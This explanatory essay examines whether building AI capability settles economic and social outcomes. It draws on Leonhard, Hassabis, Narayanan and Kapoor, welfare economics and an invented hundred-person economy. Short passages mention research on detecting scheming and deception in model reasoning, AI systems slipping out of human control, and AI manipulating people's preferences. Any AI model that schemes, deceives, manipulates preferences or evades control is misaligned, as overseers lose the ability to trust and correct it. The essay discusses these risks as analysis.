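# Technology, economics and society in the AI transition, and whether building capability settles the outcome

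## What are the technology, economics and society layers of the AI transition?

The AI transition is the period in which artificial intelligence takes on more and more of the thinking that only people used to do, and economies and societies change as a result. In *The 3 layers of the AI Transition. Intelligence Like Water?*, a blog post of June 9, 2026, Gerd Leonhard sorts the questions it raises into three layers. The technology layer is the work of building AI systems that outperform people on many cognitive tasks, and of making intelligence cheap and plentiful. Its question is "Can we do it?" In the economics layer, productivity surges, expertise loses most of its price, and labour markets, ownership and the distribution of wealth have to adapt. Its question is "How do we organize society around abundance?" Leonhard calls the third layer human meaning, though other writers would call it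 society. In this layer, intelligence no longer sets people apart, achievement is no longer a safe basis for identity, and the question is "What gives life meaning when survival and work are largely automated?"

Leonhard is a keynote speaker and filmmaker who calls himself a futurist and public thinker. The post is about a page long and offers no evidence for its scheme, so it is useful for identifying the questions but not for supporting any particular answer.

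Leonhard's map also assumes some answers. The economics layer begins with a surge in productivity, as if the existence of the machines were enough to produce one, and the question about meaning assumes that machines do most of the work. Each question therefore presupposes a generous answer to the one before it. However, after writing that labour markets, ownership and wealth distribution must adapt, Leonhard adds in brackets that they don't. If they can fail to adapt, then building the technology has not settled how the economy turns out.

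### Hassabis's version

The scheme's better-known source is Demis Hassabis, a Nobel laureate who runs Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory. Leonhard took it from a post on the social network X, whose writer announced that Hassabis had just handed civilisation's future to the philosophers.

In January 2026, Hassabis and Dario Amodei, who runs the rival laboratory Anthropic, spoke at a session titled "The Day After AGI" at the World Economic Forum's annual meeting in Davos. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a system that matches people across all or nearly all cognitive tasks. The moderator, Zanny Minton Beddoes of *The Economist*, asked whether governments had grasped the scale of what was coming. According to the Forum's transcript, Hassabis replied that far too little work was going on, and that he was surprised how few professional economists were thinking about what happens after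 AGI. If the technical side goes well, he said, there may be ways to share the new wealth more fairly, but he did not know whether the right institutions existed to do it. He worried more about meaning and purpose, and the many things besides pay that people get from their jobs, and said the economics "may be easier to solve, strangely, than what happens to the human condition".

Hassabis ranked the two problems by difficulty in conversation and gave no argument for the ranking. If nobody knows whether the institutions for sharing the wealth exist, it is hard to be confident that sharing it is the easier problem. He still expects people to find new answers to the harder one. They already do a great deal, from extreme sports to art, that has little to do with economic gain.

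Six months later, Hassabis put the division in writing in *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, an essay published on his Substack on July 14, 2026, alongside an interview in Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026). He spends most of the essay on a plan for an American standards body that would test the most advanced models before release. Near the end, he turns to what would remain "even if we solve these hard technical challenges". He lists economic questions (what new economic models would let everyone thrive once scarcity is over) and philosophical ones (which values to live by, where purpose will come from, how the human condition might change). He adds that technologists cannot and should not resolve these on their own.

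The words "even if" imply only that solving the technical problems is not enough to solve the others. Hassabis also thinks it is necessary, since he writes that the gains in science and growth depend on getting the technical foundations right. This is compatible with the technology strongly influencing everything else. Some ways of building AI might make a very unequal distribution of income far more likely than others would, but economic questions would still remain after the technical problems were solved.

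Hassabis uses "technical challenges" to mean the dangers of AI: cyberattacks, nuclear and biological threats, and the difficulty of keeping control of systems that act on their own and improve themselves. Leonhard's technical question, "Can we do it?", is about whether the technology can be built. Hassabis takes that nearly for granted, with AGI "probably only a few short years away". A laboratory could therefore succeed in building a system and still leave the problems Hassabis describes unsolved.

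The topics of a later set of essays from the DeepMind Institute come close to Leonhard's three layers, whether or not by design, with safety in the place of technology. Curi (2026), in *Google, DeepMind launch institute to explore AGI*, reported that the institute launched on September 16 as a forum where Google, DeepMind and outside researchers are to take up the largest questions about AGI. It opened with a handful of essays, including one by Hassabis. Rohin Shah and Anca Dragan wrote about reading a model's written reasoning for signs of scheming and deception, Julian Jacobs and Alex Imas assessed eleven economic policies, and Stephen Cave of the University of Cambridge wrote about utopia.

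### Capability, diffusion and the other basic terms

Arguments about the layers go wrong most easily when they confuse what a machine can do with what happens once people have it. Capability is what an AI system can do at a given cost and reliability, whether or not anyone uses it for that. A system that drafts a sound contract nine times in ten for a dollar has a different capability from one that does so every time for a thousand dollars, and a law firm would use them for different things, if it used them at all.

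Diffusion is the spread of a technology through firms, households and institutions, including the changes they make to use it. Leonhard's technology layer mixes capability with diffusion, because making intelligence "widely available" is a step towards diffusion.

Productivity is the output that a worker, firm or economy gets from a given amount of input, usually an hour of work. The labour share is the part of national income that goes to people for their work rather than to the owners of capital. Rising productivity does not guarantee rising pay. An economy might produce 100 units a year and pay workers 60 of them. If productivity doubles, hours stay the same and the labour share falls from 60 to 30 per cent, the economy produces 200 units but workers still receive 60.

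Transformative AI is AI that changes the economy and society about as much as the Industrial Revolution did, or more. The comparison goes back to Holden Karnofsky, who used it in 2016 while at the funder Open Philanthropy. Hassabis expects AI to have perhaps ten times the impact of the Industrial Revolution at ten times the speed.

AGI and transformative AI are easy to confuse, but AGI is defined by its abilities and transformative AI by its effects. The difference matters when considering what building capability decides. Transformative AI transforms the economy by definition, but whether AGI, or AI at any stated level of capability, would do so depends on facts about the world.

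AGI is also loosely defined. In the July essay Hassabis defines it as a system with all the cognitive capabilities of the brain, and at Davos he counted working robots as part of it. Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, use the term for a world in which AI outperforms the vast majority of current workers, especially those whose jobs are not very physical. AGI could therefore arrive under their definition, but not under the one Hassabis used at Davos, while robots still struggle with household tasks such as washing dishes. Two people who say "after AGI" may be picturing quite different economies.

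### Four other divisions

Researchers have cut up the same subject in other ways, mostly because they wanted a different kind of help from the cut.

In *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence*, Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone (2019) grade AI by its potential effects, to clarify how large a change people mean when they say AI will "transform" something. At every level, the change must be practically irreversible, meaning that even a determined and well-resourced group could not undo it. The levels differ in how broad and how extreme the change is. Narrowly transformative AI permanently changes one domain, as nuclear weapons changed warfare. Transformative AI changes most important parts of life, as electricity did, and is indicated by a general rise in productivity. Radically transformative AI shifts the basic measures of human progress, as the agricultural and industrial revolutions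 did. This top level corresponds to what Karnofsky called simply "transformative AI", which can confuse people who read both literatures.

They think AI could reach the narrow level through wider use of existing systems, with no further technical advance, and they give surveillance and autonomous weapons as examples. If they are right, two countries with identical technology could have very different outcomes, depending on how widely each uses it.

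Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, divide the path of a technology into stages. In an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they define invention as the development of new AI methods, innovation as the making of products from those methods, and adoption as the decision by a person or firm to use a product. Diffusion is the wider social process by which use grows, and for a disruptive technology it may require new ways of organising firms, new norms and new laws. *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan's set of slides on the same work, gives an example for each step. Large language models are the invention, an AI code editor is the product, and people who use AI to make simple apps for themselves are early adopters. The last step in the slides is "adaptation", and the example is extreme personalisation, presumably of software. Narayanan and Kapoor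 argue that economic change will take decades because each stage has its own speed limit.

In *The Curve & Economic Impacts of AI*, his notes from a conference, Tom Cunningham (2025) arranges the available evidence as a waterfall. At the top are benchmarks, which measure capability. Below them come studies of uplift, which measure how much more people get done when they use AI, then data on who has adopted it, then data on which tasks they use it for. Changes in hiring and wages are at the bottom. He complains that researchers collect all this with very little theory of how movement at one level should show up at the next. He also notes that many people publish forecasts of capability, but very few publish forecasts of AI's effects on wages or employment.

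Karger and colleagues point out that any prediction of AI's economic effects combines predictions about how good the systems will get and how far they will spread. They also note that debates often merge three questions: whether capabilities will advance enough for AI to do, or help with, a large amount of valuable work; how that would affect growth, employment and inequality; and what governments should do about it. To separate these questions, they surveyed economists, AI company staff, policy researchers, forecasters with strong track records and members of the public. Respondents forecast the economy on the assumption that AI had reached a stated level of capability by 2030, so any remaining disagreement was about its effects. The levels described capability, not adoption, and an ability counted as achieved only if AI could match humans on both cost and reliability.

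| Scheme | What it sorts | Parts, in order | What it is for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone | Sizes of effect | Narrowly transformative, transformative, radically transformative | Making plain how large a change a speaker means |
| Narayanan and Kapoor | Stages in time | Invention, innovation, adoption, diffusion | Explaining how fast a new method changes the economy |
| Cunningham | Kinds of data | Capability, uplift, adoption, usage, economic effects | Organising measurement and showing where theory is missing |
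| Karger and colleagues | Questions for forecasters | Capability, economic outcomes, policy | Separating disagreement about AI from disagreement about its effects |

All four distinguish between a capable machine and a changed economy, though Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone do so only by speaking of "potential" effects. The other three treat the gap between the two as something to study. Cunningham divides it most finely, showing how many separate conditions must be met before capability changes the economy. For example, a model can score well on a benchmark but give its users little uplift, or give a large uplift but have few users.

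Policy is an awkward third item for Karger and colleagues. They say that the best policy depends on the answers about capability and economic effects, but growth and employment under very capable AI will also depend partly on what governments have done by then. They partly address this by asking respondents to predict how six particular policies would affect output and the share of people in the labour force.

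### Society as adaptation and society as meaning

"Society" means different things in these schemes. Narayanan and Kapoor use it to mean adaptation, in which firms reorganise and norms and laws change. Leonhard and Hassabis use it to mean what people live for once they no longer have to work.

The two senses of "society", adaptation and meaning, belong at different points in the sequence. Adaptation comes between the technology and most of the economic gains, and can delay those gains, because a firm that has not reorganised around a tool gets little from it. The question of meaning comes last, because nobody needs a new purpose in place of a job until the job has gone. That requires the technology to work, firms to adopt it, and somebody to pay the people whose labour is no longer wanted. The speed of adaptation therefore helps determine when the question of meaning arises, and for how many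 people at once.

They also require different evidence. Adaptation leaves records, such as adoption surveys, hours of use, statutes and firms' organisation charts, so a researcher can check whether it has happened in a given year. To judge whether people can live well without needing to work, a worry John Maynard Keynes raised in 1930, researchers need studies of well-being and the history of people who have already had the chance. A society could also succeed at one and fail at the other. For example, it might efficiently rewrite its laws and reorganise its firms but leave millions of people with nothing they care to do.

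Stephen Cave (2026), in *Principles for a New Utopianism*, gives the word a further sense by treating the social question as a choice. If AGI is going to transform society, he argues, people have to decide which transformations they want. He asks for a pragmatic utopianism, chastened by twentieth-century attempts at utopia. Such a choice is possible only if the technology leaves something to choose. Technological determinism, the view that technology largely determines the form that economies and societies take, implies that it leaves little. Narayanan and Kapoor reject determinism outright, and Hassabis rejects it in effect when he writes that "the future is not yet written".

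### What Leonhard's layers leave out

Leonhard's scheme leaves out political power and control of the AI itself. He comes closest to addressing power when he lists "ownership" in the economics layer among the things that have to adapt.

At Davos, Amodei listed five worries that illustrate the gap. The first was how people will keep control of highly autonomous systems that are smarter than any human. The second was how to stop individuals from misusing them, for bioterrorism among other things, and the third was how to stop misuse by states, where he named the Chinese Communist Party and other authoritarian governments. The fourth was the economic effects, and the fifth was whatever nobody has thought of yet, which he suspected might be the hardest to deal with. Only the fourth fits Leonhard's economics layer, and none of the five is about meaning.

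Others had included power in their accounts well before 2026. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone quote political scientist Allan Dafoe's 2018 definition of transformative AI, which refers to "radical changes in welfare, wealth or power". They add that AI surveillance could permanently strengthen authoritarian governments against dissent, and that whether it does depends more on politics than on technology. Cunningham leaves power out of the waterfall but discusses it under a separate heading in the same notes, where he asks whether AI will favour attackers or defenders in hacking, drone warfare and media manipulation. He writes that AI could clearly help both sides, and that it is unclear which would benefit more.

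The omission matters because Leonhard's question "How do we organize society around abundance?" assumes that "we" will still be able to organize it. If a small group used AI to take power, that group would decide how to share the wealth, and most people would have no say. If AI systems slipped out of human control, people might not get to decide at all. Karger and colleagues make a milder form of the same assumption when they ask which policies governments should adopt, since this takes for granted that governments will have the power to carry them out.

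People disagree about which layer the control of AI belongs to. Hassabis counts it as a technical challenge that researchers can solve if they have enough time, but he doubts they will have enough during the present commercial and geopolitical race. On that account, a political fact, the race, limits what happens in the technology layer. Narayanan and Kapoor think that people can keep control of AI without technical breakthroughs or drastic policy, so for them control hardly needs a layer of its own. Amodei regards loss of control as a real risk, though not the most likely outcome. He also said at Davos that humanity was probably bound to build AI once it began working with fire, but that how people handle it is not inevitable.

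## What would it mean for capability to settle the outcome?

Leonhard asks three questions and leaves the reader to infer that they are separate. Spelled out, the argument for separating them runs roughly like this:

1. Whether people can build AI that outperforms them at most cognitive work is a question about machines, and engineers will answer it by succeeding or failing.
2. Who gains from such AI, and how people live with it, also depends on who owns the machines, how widely firms use them, and what governments tax, permit and provide.
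3. All of that could be different while the machines stayed the same.
4. So building the machines does not settle who gains or how people live.

Much depends on what "could be different" means. If it means only that we can describe two countries with identical AI and opposite tax laws without contradicting ourselves, the argument is sound but nearly trivial. If it means that actual governments, firms and voters might choose differently, and that their choices would change people's lives considerably, the conclusion matters, but someone has to show that the premise is true.

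The argument is much older than AI. In *The Principles of Political Economy*, first published in 1848, John Stuart Mill distinguished between producing wealth and distributing it. He thought the laws of production have "the character of physical truths". For example, farmers who double the labour on a field without changing their methods will not double the food it yields, whatever they would prefer. But he thought the distribution of wealth "is a matter of human institution solely", and that people can do what they like with things once they exist.

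But the rule for sharing affects how much there is to share, because a farmer who expects to lose the harvest may plant less. Mill allowed for this. He wrote that society can choose its rules of distribution but not their consequences, which people have to discover by observation and reasoning. His claim that people are free to choose the rules is compatible with some of the choices being ruinous.

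### Four senses of "separable"

Two questions are separable when answering one leaves the other open. Someone who says the three layers are separable might be making a point about logic, forecasting, cause and effect, or the order in which to do things.

The logical claim is that being able to build a technology does not entail any particular outcome for income or social life. *Artificial Intelligence and Its Implications for Income Distribution and Unemployment* (Korinek and Stiglitz, 2017) argues that if a new technology expands what an economy can produce, and moving income between people costs nothing, then everyone could be better off. Whether everyone will be better off depends on institutions. Hardly anyone would deny the logical claim, but it decides very little, because one event can make another very likely without entailing it, as when someone strikes a match in a room full of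 gas.

The predictive, causal and temporal claims are about the world, so evidence can count against them.

Someone who knew exactly what AI systems could do in 2035, and at what cost, might still have little idea what wages would be. Separability in this predictive sense comes in degrees, and surveys like the one by Karger and colleagues offer a way to measure it. In *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics*, Keyun Ruan (2026) reviews the economic models and finds that their paths for output depend heavily on assumptions about which tasks AI can do, how much other work has to accompany it, how fast it spreads and how far firms reorganise. The range of tasks is a matter of capability, so knowing capability would remove some of the disagreement between the models, though probably not the part about diffusion and reorganisation. Ruan also warns against treating a job's "exposure" to AI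 as a forecast. Exposure describes what is technologically possible, not whether firms will adopt the technology or cut the job.

Being unable to predict an outcome is different from being able to change it. Economists may be unsure what very capable AI would do to wages because they do not understand the mechanism, even if wages would be the same under any tax system and at any speed of adoption. Conversely, if everyone knows that a government will never tax capital, they may be able to predict incomes confidently from what the technology can do, even though a different government would have produced different incomes.

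The causal claim, that events in one layer do not change events in the others, is much harder to believe. Francisco Herrera's *Governing Artificial Intelligence as a Macro Socio-Technical Regime* (2026) describes a loop in which finance pays for infrastructure such as data centres, infrastructure makes capability possible, and capability makes productivity gains possible but does not guarantee them. Expectations of those gains then bring in more finance. Herrera offers this as a conceptual scheme and does not test it on data. Still, a single causal link between layers would make the causal claim false, and investors do pay for data centres because they expect a return.

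One can reject causal separability without believing that capability settles the outcome. If profits and laws shape which systems the laboratories build, capability is partly a product of economic and social arrangements. Technological determinism requires the influence to run mostly from capability to those arrangements.

The temporal claim is that people can answer the questions in order, first building the technology, then sharing the gains, then working out how to live. This is safe only if the later questions are still open when people reach them, and the available answers are no worse. Korinek and Stiglitz describe a case where waiting raises the price. In an ideal market, workers would insure themselves against AI cutting their wages, and those who gained from AI would compensate those who lost. But this insurance is cheap only while the danger looks remote, and workers who tried to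 buy it now would face a large premium. There may never have been a good time to buy it, because by the time anyone could describe AI precisely enough to write a contract, its probability was already above zero.

Waiting also has an advantage, which the same paper mentions in a footnote. It is hard to write a contract about something nobody has invented. Once it exists, everyone knows what it is, and a government can direct help to the people it has actually hurt. Herrera stresses that a bad arrangement becomes harder to correct as firms build routines around a system and markets form around its suppliers, and therefore wants governance to act at every stage, not only after deployment. The claim about timing is probably true of some questions and false of others. A legislature can revise a tax rate every year, but it can't as easily take apart an industry that has grown up around a single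 supplier.

### The test for "settling"

Capability settles an outcome if it would be much the same under every realistic set of economic and social arrangements. The test is to hold capability fixed, vary ownership, taxation, the extent of adoption and so on within realistic limits, and see how much the outcome changes.

People will disagree most about what is "realistic". Two economists could agree on every effect of a tax on capital and still disagree about whether capability settles incomes, because one of them thinks no government could pass the tax. The test also has to be applied to each outcome separately. For example, capability might settle that translators earn less from translating, but not whether they end up poor. And an influence can be very strong without settling the outcome. AI might account for nearly all the growth in a country's income over a decade and still leave open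 who receives it.

### An economy of a hundred people

An invented economy can illustrate the test. A hundred people produce 100 units of output a year, of which 60 are paid as wages and 40 go to the owners of capital. Everyone earns the same wage of 0.6 units. Ten people own 90 per cent of the capital, and the other ninety own the rest. The ninety therefore receive 54 units in wages and 4 from capital, a total of 58.

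AI then makes it possible to produce 300 units, with only 10 per cent of income going to labour. If firms adopt it fully and ownership does not change, wages come to 30 and capital income to 270. The ninety receive 27 from wages and 27 from capital. Their total of 54 is slightly less than they had before, even though output has tripled.

Now suppose the government taxes capital income at 30 per cent and divides the proceeds equally among all hundred people. The tax raises 81. The ninety keep their 27 in wages and 18.9 of their capital income, and they collect 72.9 in payments, for a total of about 119.

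Alternatively, adoption stalls. The same AI exists, but firms use it for so few tasks that output reaches only 150, and labour keeps its old share of 60 per cent. The ninety receive 81 in wages and 6 from capital, a total of 87.

| Case | Output | Labour share | Income of the ninety | Income of the ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | 100 | 60% | 58 | 42 |
| Full adoption, no new tax | 300 | 10% | 54 | 246 |
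| Full adoption, 30% tax on capital income | 300 | 10% | 119 | 181 |
| Stalled adoption | 150 | 60% | 87 | 63 |

Capability is the same in the last three cases, but the income of the ninety ranges from 54 to 119. If all three are realistic, capability does not settle what most people receive. It does not settle total output either, because firms might not adopt the technology. The ninety are also better off in the stalled economy than in the one that is twice as productive but has no new tax.

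The ten owners gain in all three cases. With full adoption, the government would have to tax capital income at more than 94 per cent to push them below the 42 they started with. So unless such a tax is realistic, capability nearly settles that the owners gain, but not what happens to everyone else.

These results depend on the hundred people owning all the capital, with no foreign shareholders, and on everyone keeping a job at the same wage. They also depend on labour keeping its whole share in the stalled case. If that share fell halfway, to 35 per cent, the ninety would receive 57 instead of 87 and would gain nothing from stalled adoption.

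The most important assumptions are that the tax does not shrink output and that the government can enact it. Even if the tax did shrink output, the ninety would receive 39.6 per cent of it, so output could fall from 300 to about 147 before they were back at 58. This calculation covers only a single year, though, and a tax that discouraged investment every year would do more damage over time.

Korinek and Stiglitz study a related problem in a model where innovators build machines that replace workers. They find that a tax on capital can compensate the workers if the supply of capital does not respond much to the tax. They also doubt that innovators need very high returns to keep working. They write that there is little reason to think Bill Gates would have innovated or invested much less if the government had told him in advance that it would take half his returns above $10 billion. That is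 a guess about one man, but it is relevant to an economy in which ten people receive most of the income.

The ten might use their new wealth to prevent the tax from being enacted. If they could always do so, the 119 would fall outside the realistic range.

### The second welfare theorem

Economists have a formal reason for treating the efficiency of an economy and the division of its income as separate problems. An allocation of goods is Pareto efficient if no change could make one person better off without making someone else worse off. Peter Hammond (1997), in *The Efficiency Theorems and Market Failure*, points out that a society can be Pareto efficient even when one dictator consumes everything except what keeps his slaves alive. There are also many efficient allocations. With *n* people, the choice among them typically has *n* − 1 degrees of freedom, or 99 in a hundred-person economy.

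Kenneth Arrow and Gérard Debreu put the second fundamental theorem of welfare economics into its modern form in the 1950s. According to the theorem, under certain conditions, a government can reach any efficient allocation it chooses by redistributing wealth at the start and then leaving the rest to competitive markets.

The reasoning goes as follows. At an efficient allocation, people must all be willing to trade a little of one good for a little of another at the same rate, since otherwise two of them could swap and both gain. Those common rates can serve as prices. The government then adjusts each person's wealth until that person can just afford the intended bundle of goods. In symbols, person *i* can buy any bundle $x_i$ that satisfies

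$$p \cdot x_i \le p \cdot \omega_i + T_i$$

where $p$ is the list of prices, $\omega_i$ is what the person owned to begin with, and $T_i$ is the transfer, positive for some people and negative for others, with all the transfers adding up to zero. If the conditions hold, the intended bundle is the best one each person can afford, so people buy it without further instruction.

Stiglitz (1991) explains in *The Invisible Hand and Modern Welfare Economics* why the theorem matters so much to economists. If it described real economies, people who thought too much wealth was in too few hands could ask the government to redistribute it, but they could not blame capitalism. Applied to AI, the theorem would mean that firms could pursue the most productive technology while governments dealt with fairness by moving money.

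The conditions are demanding. In plain words, Hammond's version requires the following:

- A competitive market exists for everything people want to trade, including goods for future delivery and insurance against uncertain events, and no buyer or seller is large enough to influence prices.
- People like a mixture of two equally good bundles at least as much as either one alone, and production has no economies of scale.
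- Wealth is not so concentrated that the rich could gain nothing more even by taking everything the others have.
- The government makes the right transfers before trading begins.

Hammond adds a few technical conditions, and warns that the same starting wealth may allow several market outcomes, some much worse than the one the government wanted. The condition that rules out economies of scale looks especially hard for AI to meet, because training a large model is a fixed cost, which a firm pays once however much it sells. Stiglitz notes that research and development is also a fixed cost, so industries that depend on it tend not to be perfectly competitive.

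The transfers cause the most trouble. They have to be lump-sum, meaning their size cannot depend on anything a person can change. Blaug (2007), in *The Fundamental Theorems of Modern Welfare Economics, Historically Contemplated*, suggests a tax on everyone whose last name begins with a vowel, and observes that no such tax could win political support. It would also be useless for fairness, because a government that wants to take from winners and give to losers has to identify them. Stiglitz argues that it must go by things it can observe, such as income. But people can change their incomes, and once they do so to pay less or receive more, the division of output affects the amount of output, so the government can no longer treat the two separately.

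In the hundred-person economy, the equal payment is lump-sum because people receive it whatever they do, but the tax isn't, because people can pay less by investing less. Holding output at 300 therefore assumes that redistribution is costless.

Blaug thinks the problem is worse in a growing economy, because people who expect the government to redistribute later will change what they do now, including the decisions that determine their future wealth. He cites William Baumol, who called the theorem a "fairy tale". The theorem would in any case be poor support for a plan to build AI first and share the gains afterwards, because it puts the transfers first.

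Redistribution can also raise output. Stiglitz's example is sharecropping, in which a tenant farmer gives the landlord perhaps a third or a half of the crop and so has less reason to work hard. If the tenants owned the land, that problem would disappear and output would probably rise, though the landlords would lose.

The theorem's failure removes one argument for separability, but it does not show that capability settles incomes. Korinek and Stiglitz consider whether redistribution might reduce output so much that a government could not fully compensate the workers hurt by a technology. They cannot rule this out for AI but think it is less likely than it looks, because governments can also change patent terms, competition law, education and job programmes, which alter incomes before any tax applies.

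Badly working markets are a separate danger, one that even costless transfers may not be enough to fix. Korinek and Stiglitz give the example of farming improvements around the start of the twentieth century, which drove down crop prices and farm incomes. Many farmers could not borrow the money to move to the cities and could no longer afford the goods made there, so workers in both places lost.

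Elija Perrier's *Post-AGI Economies* (2026) sets out further conditions for the theorem to hold in an economy where some AI systems far outperform the institutions meant to check them. Regulators would have to be able to verify that the economy had reached the intended allocation and was not merely imitating it. AI systems would also have to refrain from manipulating what people want, or some institution would have to govern the manipulation. The theorem judges outcomes by people's preferences, so a system that reshapes those preferences changes both the outcome and the standard for judging it.

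Perrier also allows for rights that no amount of goods can replace. If control over one's own decisions is such a right, a government cannot compensate people for losing it with cash and has to protect it directly. The paper is theoretical and does not estimate how often real systems would break these conditions. But the conditions on checking and manipulation should become harder to meet as AI improves, so the standard argument for producing first and dividing separately is weakest for the most capable systems.

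## Why can a capable technology take years to change the economy?

In one version of the hundred-person economy, adoption stalled, and an AI that could have tripled output raised it by only 50%. Whether anything like that could really happen depends on how much has to happen between building a working machine and changing the economy. The best-known argument that a great deal has to happen is *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay Narayanan and Kapoor published in April 2025. Despite the title, which has misled people, they put AI in a class with electricity and the internet and expect it to transform the economy. But they expect this to take decades, because each stage of a technology's path has a speed limit.

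### Speed limits from the laboratory to the law

Narayanan and Kapoor put the least weight on the invention of new methods, and think the economic effects would be slow even if methods improved arbitrarily fast. The obstacles they see to invention are that researchers crowd around fashionable ideas (for decades most neglected neural networks, the basis of today's AI), new approaches need costly hardware, and companies share less of their work than they used to.

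Narayanan and Kapoor won new sympathisers after the disappointing launch of OpenAI's GPT-5 model, but in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025) they told those readers that they had possibly missed the point. A new model's capability, whether disappointing or impressive, is not evidence for or against their argument. Refuting it would take a surge in economic output or a collapse in employment soon after a model's release.

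The next stage, innovation, turns methods into products, and the consequences of mistakes limit its speed. AlphaZero, DeepMind's game-playing program, learned chess in hours by playing against itself. Developers of self-driving cars used a similar loop, in which better cars collected better data, which improved the cars further. This took more than two decades, because a crash is more serious than a lost game and each round of driving could be only somewhat more ambitious than the last. Booking travel is safer than driving, but wrong bookings are still expensive enough to make trial and error awkward. Organisations also leave much of what they know unwritten, so developers may have to learn it sector by sector, or even firm by firm, and privacy rules limit what they can reuse elsewhere.

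This part of the argument assumes that AI needs feedback from each new setting. Second Thoughts' *Lab vs. Life*, an outside reading of the essay, mentions the possible reply that a system with superhuman coding skills may have picked up general abilities that let it advance elsewhere without much feedback. If so, the limit on products would loosen as models improved.

Adoption depends on users, who need time to change their habits. Narayanan and Kapoor cite a survey from August 2024 in which 40 per cent of American adults used generative AI. Most used it so rarely that it accounted for only 0.5 to 3.5 per cent of working hours. Use has grown a great deal since, but the difference between how many people use AI and how much they use it still matters when reading newer figures. In the guide they write that "deployment is not diffusion". A company can give hundreds of millions of people access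 to a new feature overnight, but access alone isn't enough to know how long people use it, or for what. Their example is OpenAI's "thinking" models, which reason at length before they answer. Almost a year after the release, fewer than 1 per cent of ChatGPT users used one on any given day.

They are also unimpressed by a popular chart showing that ChatGPT reached 100 million users in about two months. ChatGPT apparently took another year to reach 200 million, and two months is too short for anybody to have reorganised their work.

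Changes that people can't make alone are the slowest. Earlier research by Narayanan and Kapoor listed about 50 uses of software that makes decisions about people based on predictions, such as whether a defendant will commit another crime. Most relied on simple, decades-old statistical methods, and none used transformers, the kind of neural network behind today's chatbots. Safety is a large part of the reason, since it is hard to anticipate every way a complicated model might fail. Epic, which makes hospital software, sold a tool for predicting sepsis that looked accurate in the company's own validation, but its inputs during development had included whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis. In hospitals, the tool missed two thirds of cases and overwhelmed doctors with false alarms.

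Regulators enforce some of these limits, but others persist even though almost everyone would like them gone. In the guide, Narayanan and Kapoor give the example of air traffic control, which still runs on mid-twentieth-century technology despite the enormous cost of not replacing it.

The sepsis tool and air traffic control support different conclusions. The sepsis tool was bad at its job, so a better one might have spread quickly. Reliability is part of capability, so hospitals that reject an unreliable tool are responding to a lack of capability. In air traffic control, better technology has existed for a long time and institutions have failed to install it. Only cases like this show that two countries with equally good machines could end up with quite different economies.

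### Why a high score may not mean a useful system

Narayanan and Kapoor think many people expect sudden economic change because they misread benchmarks. OpenAI's GPT-4, released in 2023, reportedly scored in the top tenth of candidates on the American bar exam. The exam tests knowledge of the law heavily, which language models are good at retrieving, but tests little of the work lawyers do day to day. The general problem is construct validity, or whether a test measures what people think it measures.

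Benchmark scores may tend to overstate AI's economic effects. Sorting legal requests by area of law is easy to turn into a benchmark because it has clear right answers. Preparing a legal filing is harder to benchmark because good lawyers may disagree about strategy, but automating it would change the profession far more. If this is typical, the tasks that researchers can score most easily are the ones that matter least, and AI will keep achieving high scores before it has large economic effects.

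As a remedy, they suggest building the product and testing it with professionals in realistic conditions. In 2025 they judged that such studies generally found real but modest benefits, though a few occupations, such as copywriting and translation, were already losing many jobs.

There are more recent examples in medicine. In the August post *AI in Healthcare*, Reiter (2026) points out that real patients get confused, forget things and misunderstand questions, and that their records are often wrong or incomplete. Papers about impressive medical performance usually assume perfect data. Poor data was also one of the biggest challenges in Babytalk, a project Reiter worked on around 2010, so the problem is not unique to language models.

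*Harder Than the Task* (2026) extends the point to offices. It separates technical capability from the ability to work inside an organisation, where people know different things, have authority over different decisions and want different things. Progress on technical benchmarks need not improve this second ability. However, according to the paper, the ability does not appear to be uniquely human, so it is a weak reason to expect a permanent limit on the pace of change. If a future system could find out who has to approve a purchase and why the finance department is resisting it, some of the delay now attributed to organisations would turn out to have come from a missing capability that nobody was measuring.

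### How factories adopted the electric motor

The historical case that Narayanan and Kapoor rely on comes from Paul David, an economic historian at Stanford. In the late 1980s, economists were puzzled that companies had bought so many computers but become only slightly more productive. In *The Dynamo and the Computer*, David (1990) argued that something similar had happened with the dynamo, the machine that generates electricity.

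Electric light bulbs were available by 1879, and New York and London had generating stations by 1881. Yet an observer in 1900 would have found little sign that electricity was making business more efficient, according to a History News Network article on the paper. *The Productivity Paradox*, a web page about the same history, says that less than 5 per cent of factory machinery ran on electricity by 1900.

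Factories of the time were built around a single huge steam engine, which turned shafts and belts that drove every machine in the building at the same speed. Owners stacked the machines on several floors to keep them close to the engine, and the order of work followed the shafts. Many of the first owners to electrify replaced the steam engine with a large electric motor, left everything else alone, and gained very little.

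The larger gains came when engineers gave each machine its own small motor, an arrangement called unit drive. Buteau explains in *New technologies take time to reach the productivity stats* that architects could then leave out the heavy overhead shafts and design light, single-storey factories, and managers could set out the machines in the order that materials passed through them. Narayanan and Kapoor add that workers gained more autonomy, so firms also had to hire and train people differently. Firms in many industries had to find the best arrangement by experiment. David dates the effect on manufacturing productivity to the early 1920s, about forty years after the first power stations. Even then, electricity supplied only a little over half of the power that drove factory machinery.

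Reorganisation wasn't the only reason for the delay. An owner with a serviceable steam factory had little reason to pull it down. American electricity also became much cheaper in the 1910s, and cost is part of capability, so the technology was much better for buyers in 1920 than in 1881. Capability therefore changed over those forty years. Comparing two factories in the same year that bought power at the same price, one that had kept its old shafts and one that had rebuilt, comes closer to holding capability fixed.

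Whether AI will follow the same path is less clear. David's *Understanding Digital Technology's Evolution* defended the comparison between electrification and computers against sceptics who thought the two had little in common. AI has an advantage over both because it reaches people through devices they already own. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) reports that people who expect rapid diffusion reply that a long lag is to be expected even with a technology that later transforms everything, and that AI is already spreading much faster than electricity did. Narayanan and Kapoor would dispute the comparison of speeds, but not the point about the lag. Electrification is evidence of how long the wait can be, but it gives no reason to expect the eventual change to be small.

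### How long technologies took to cross borders

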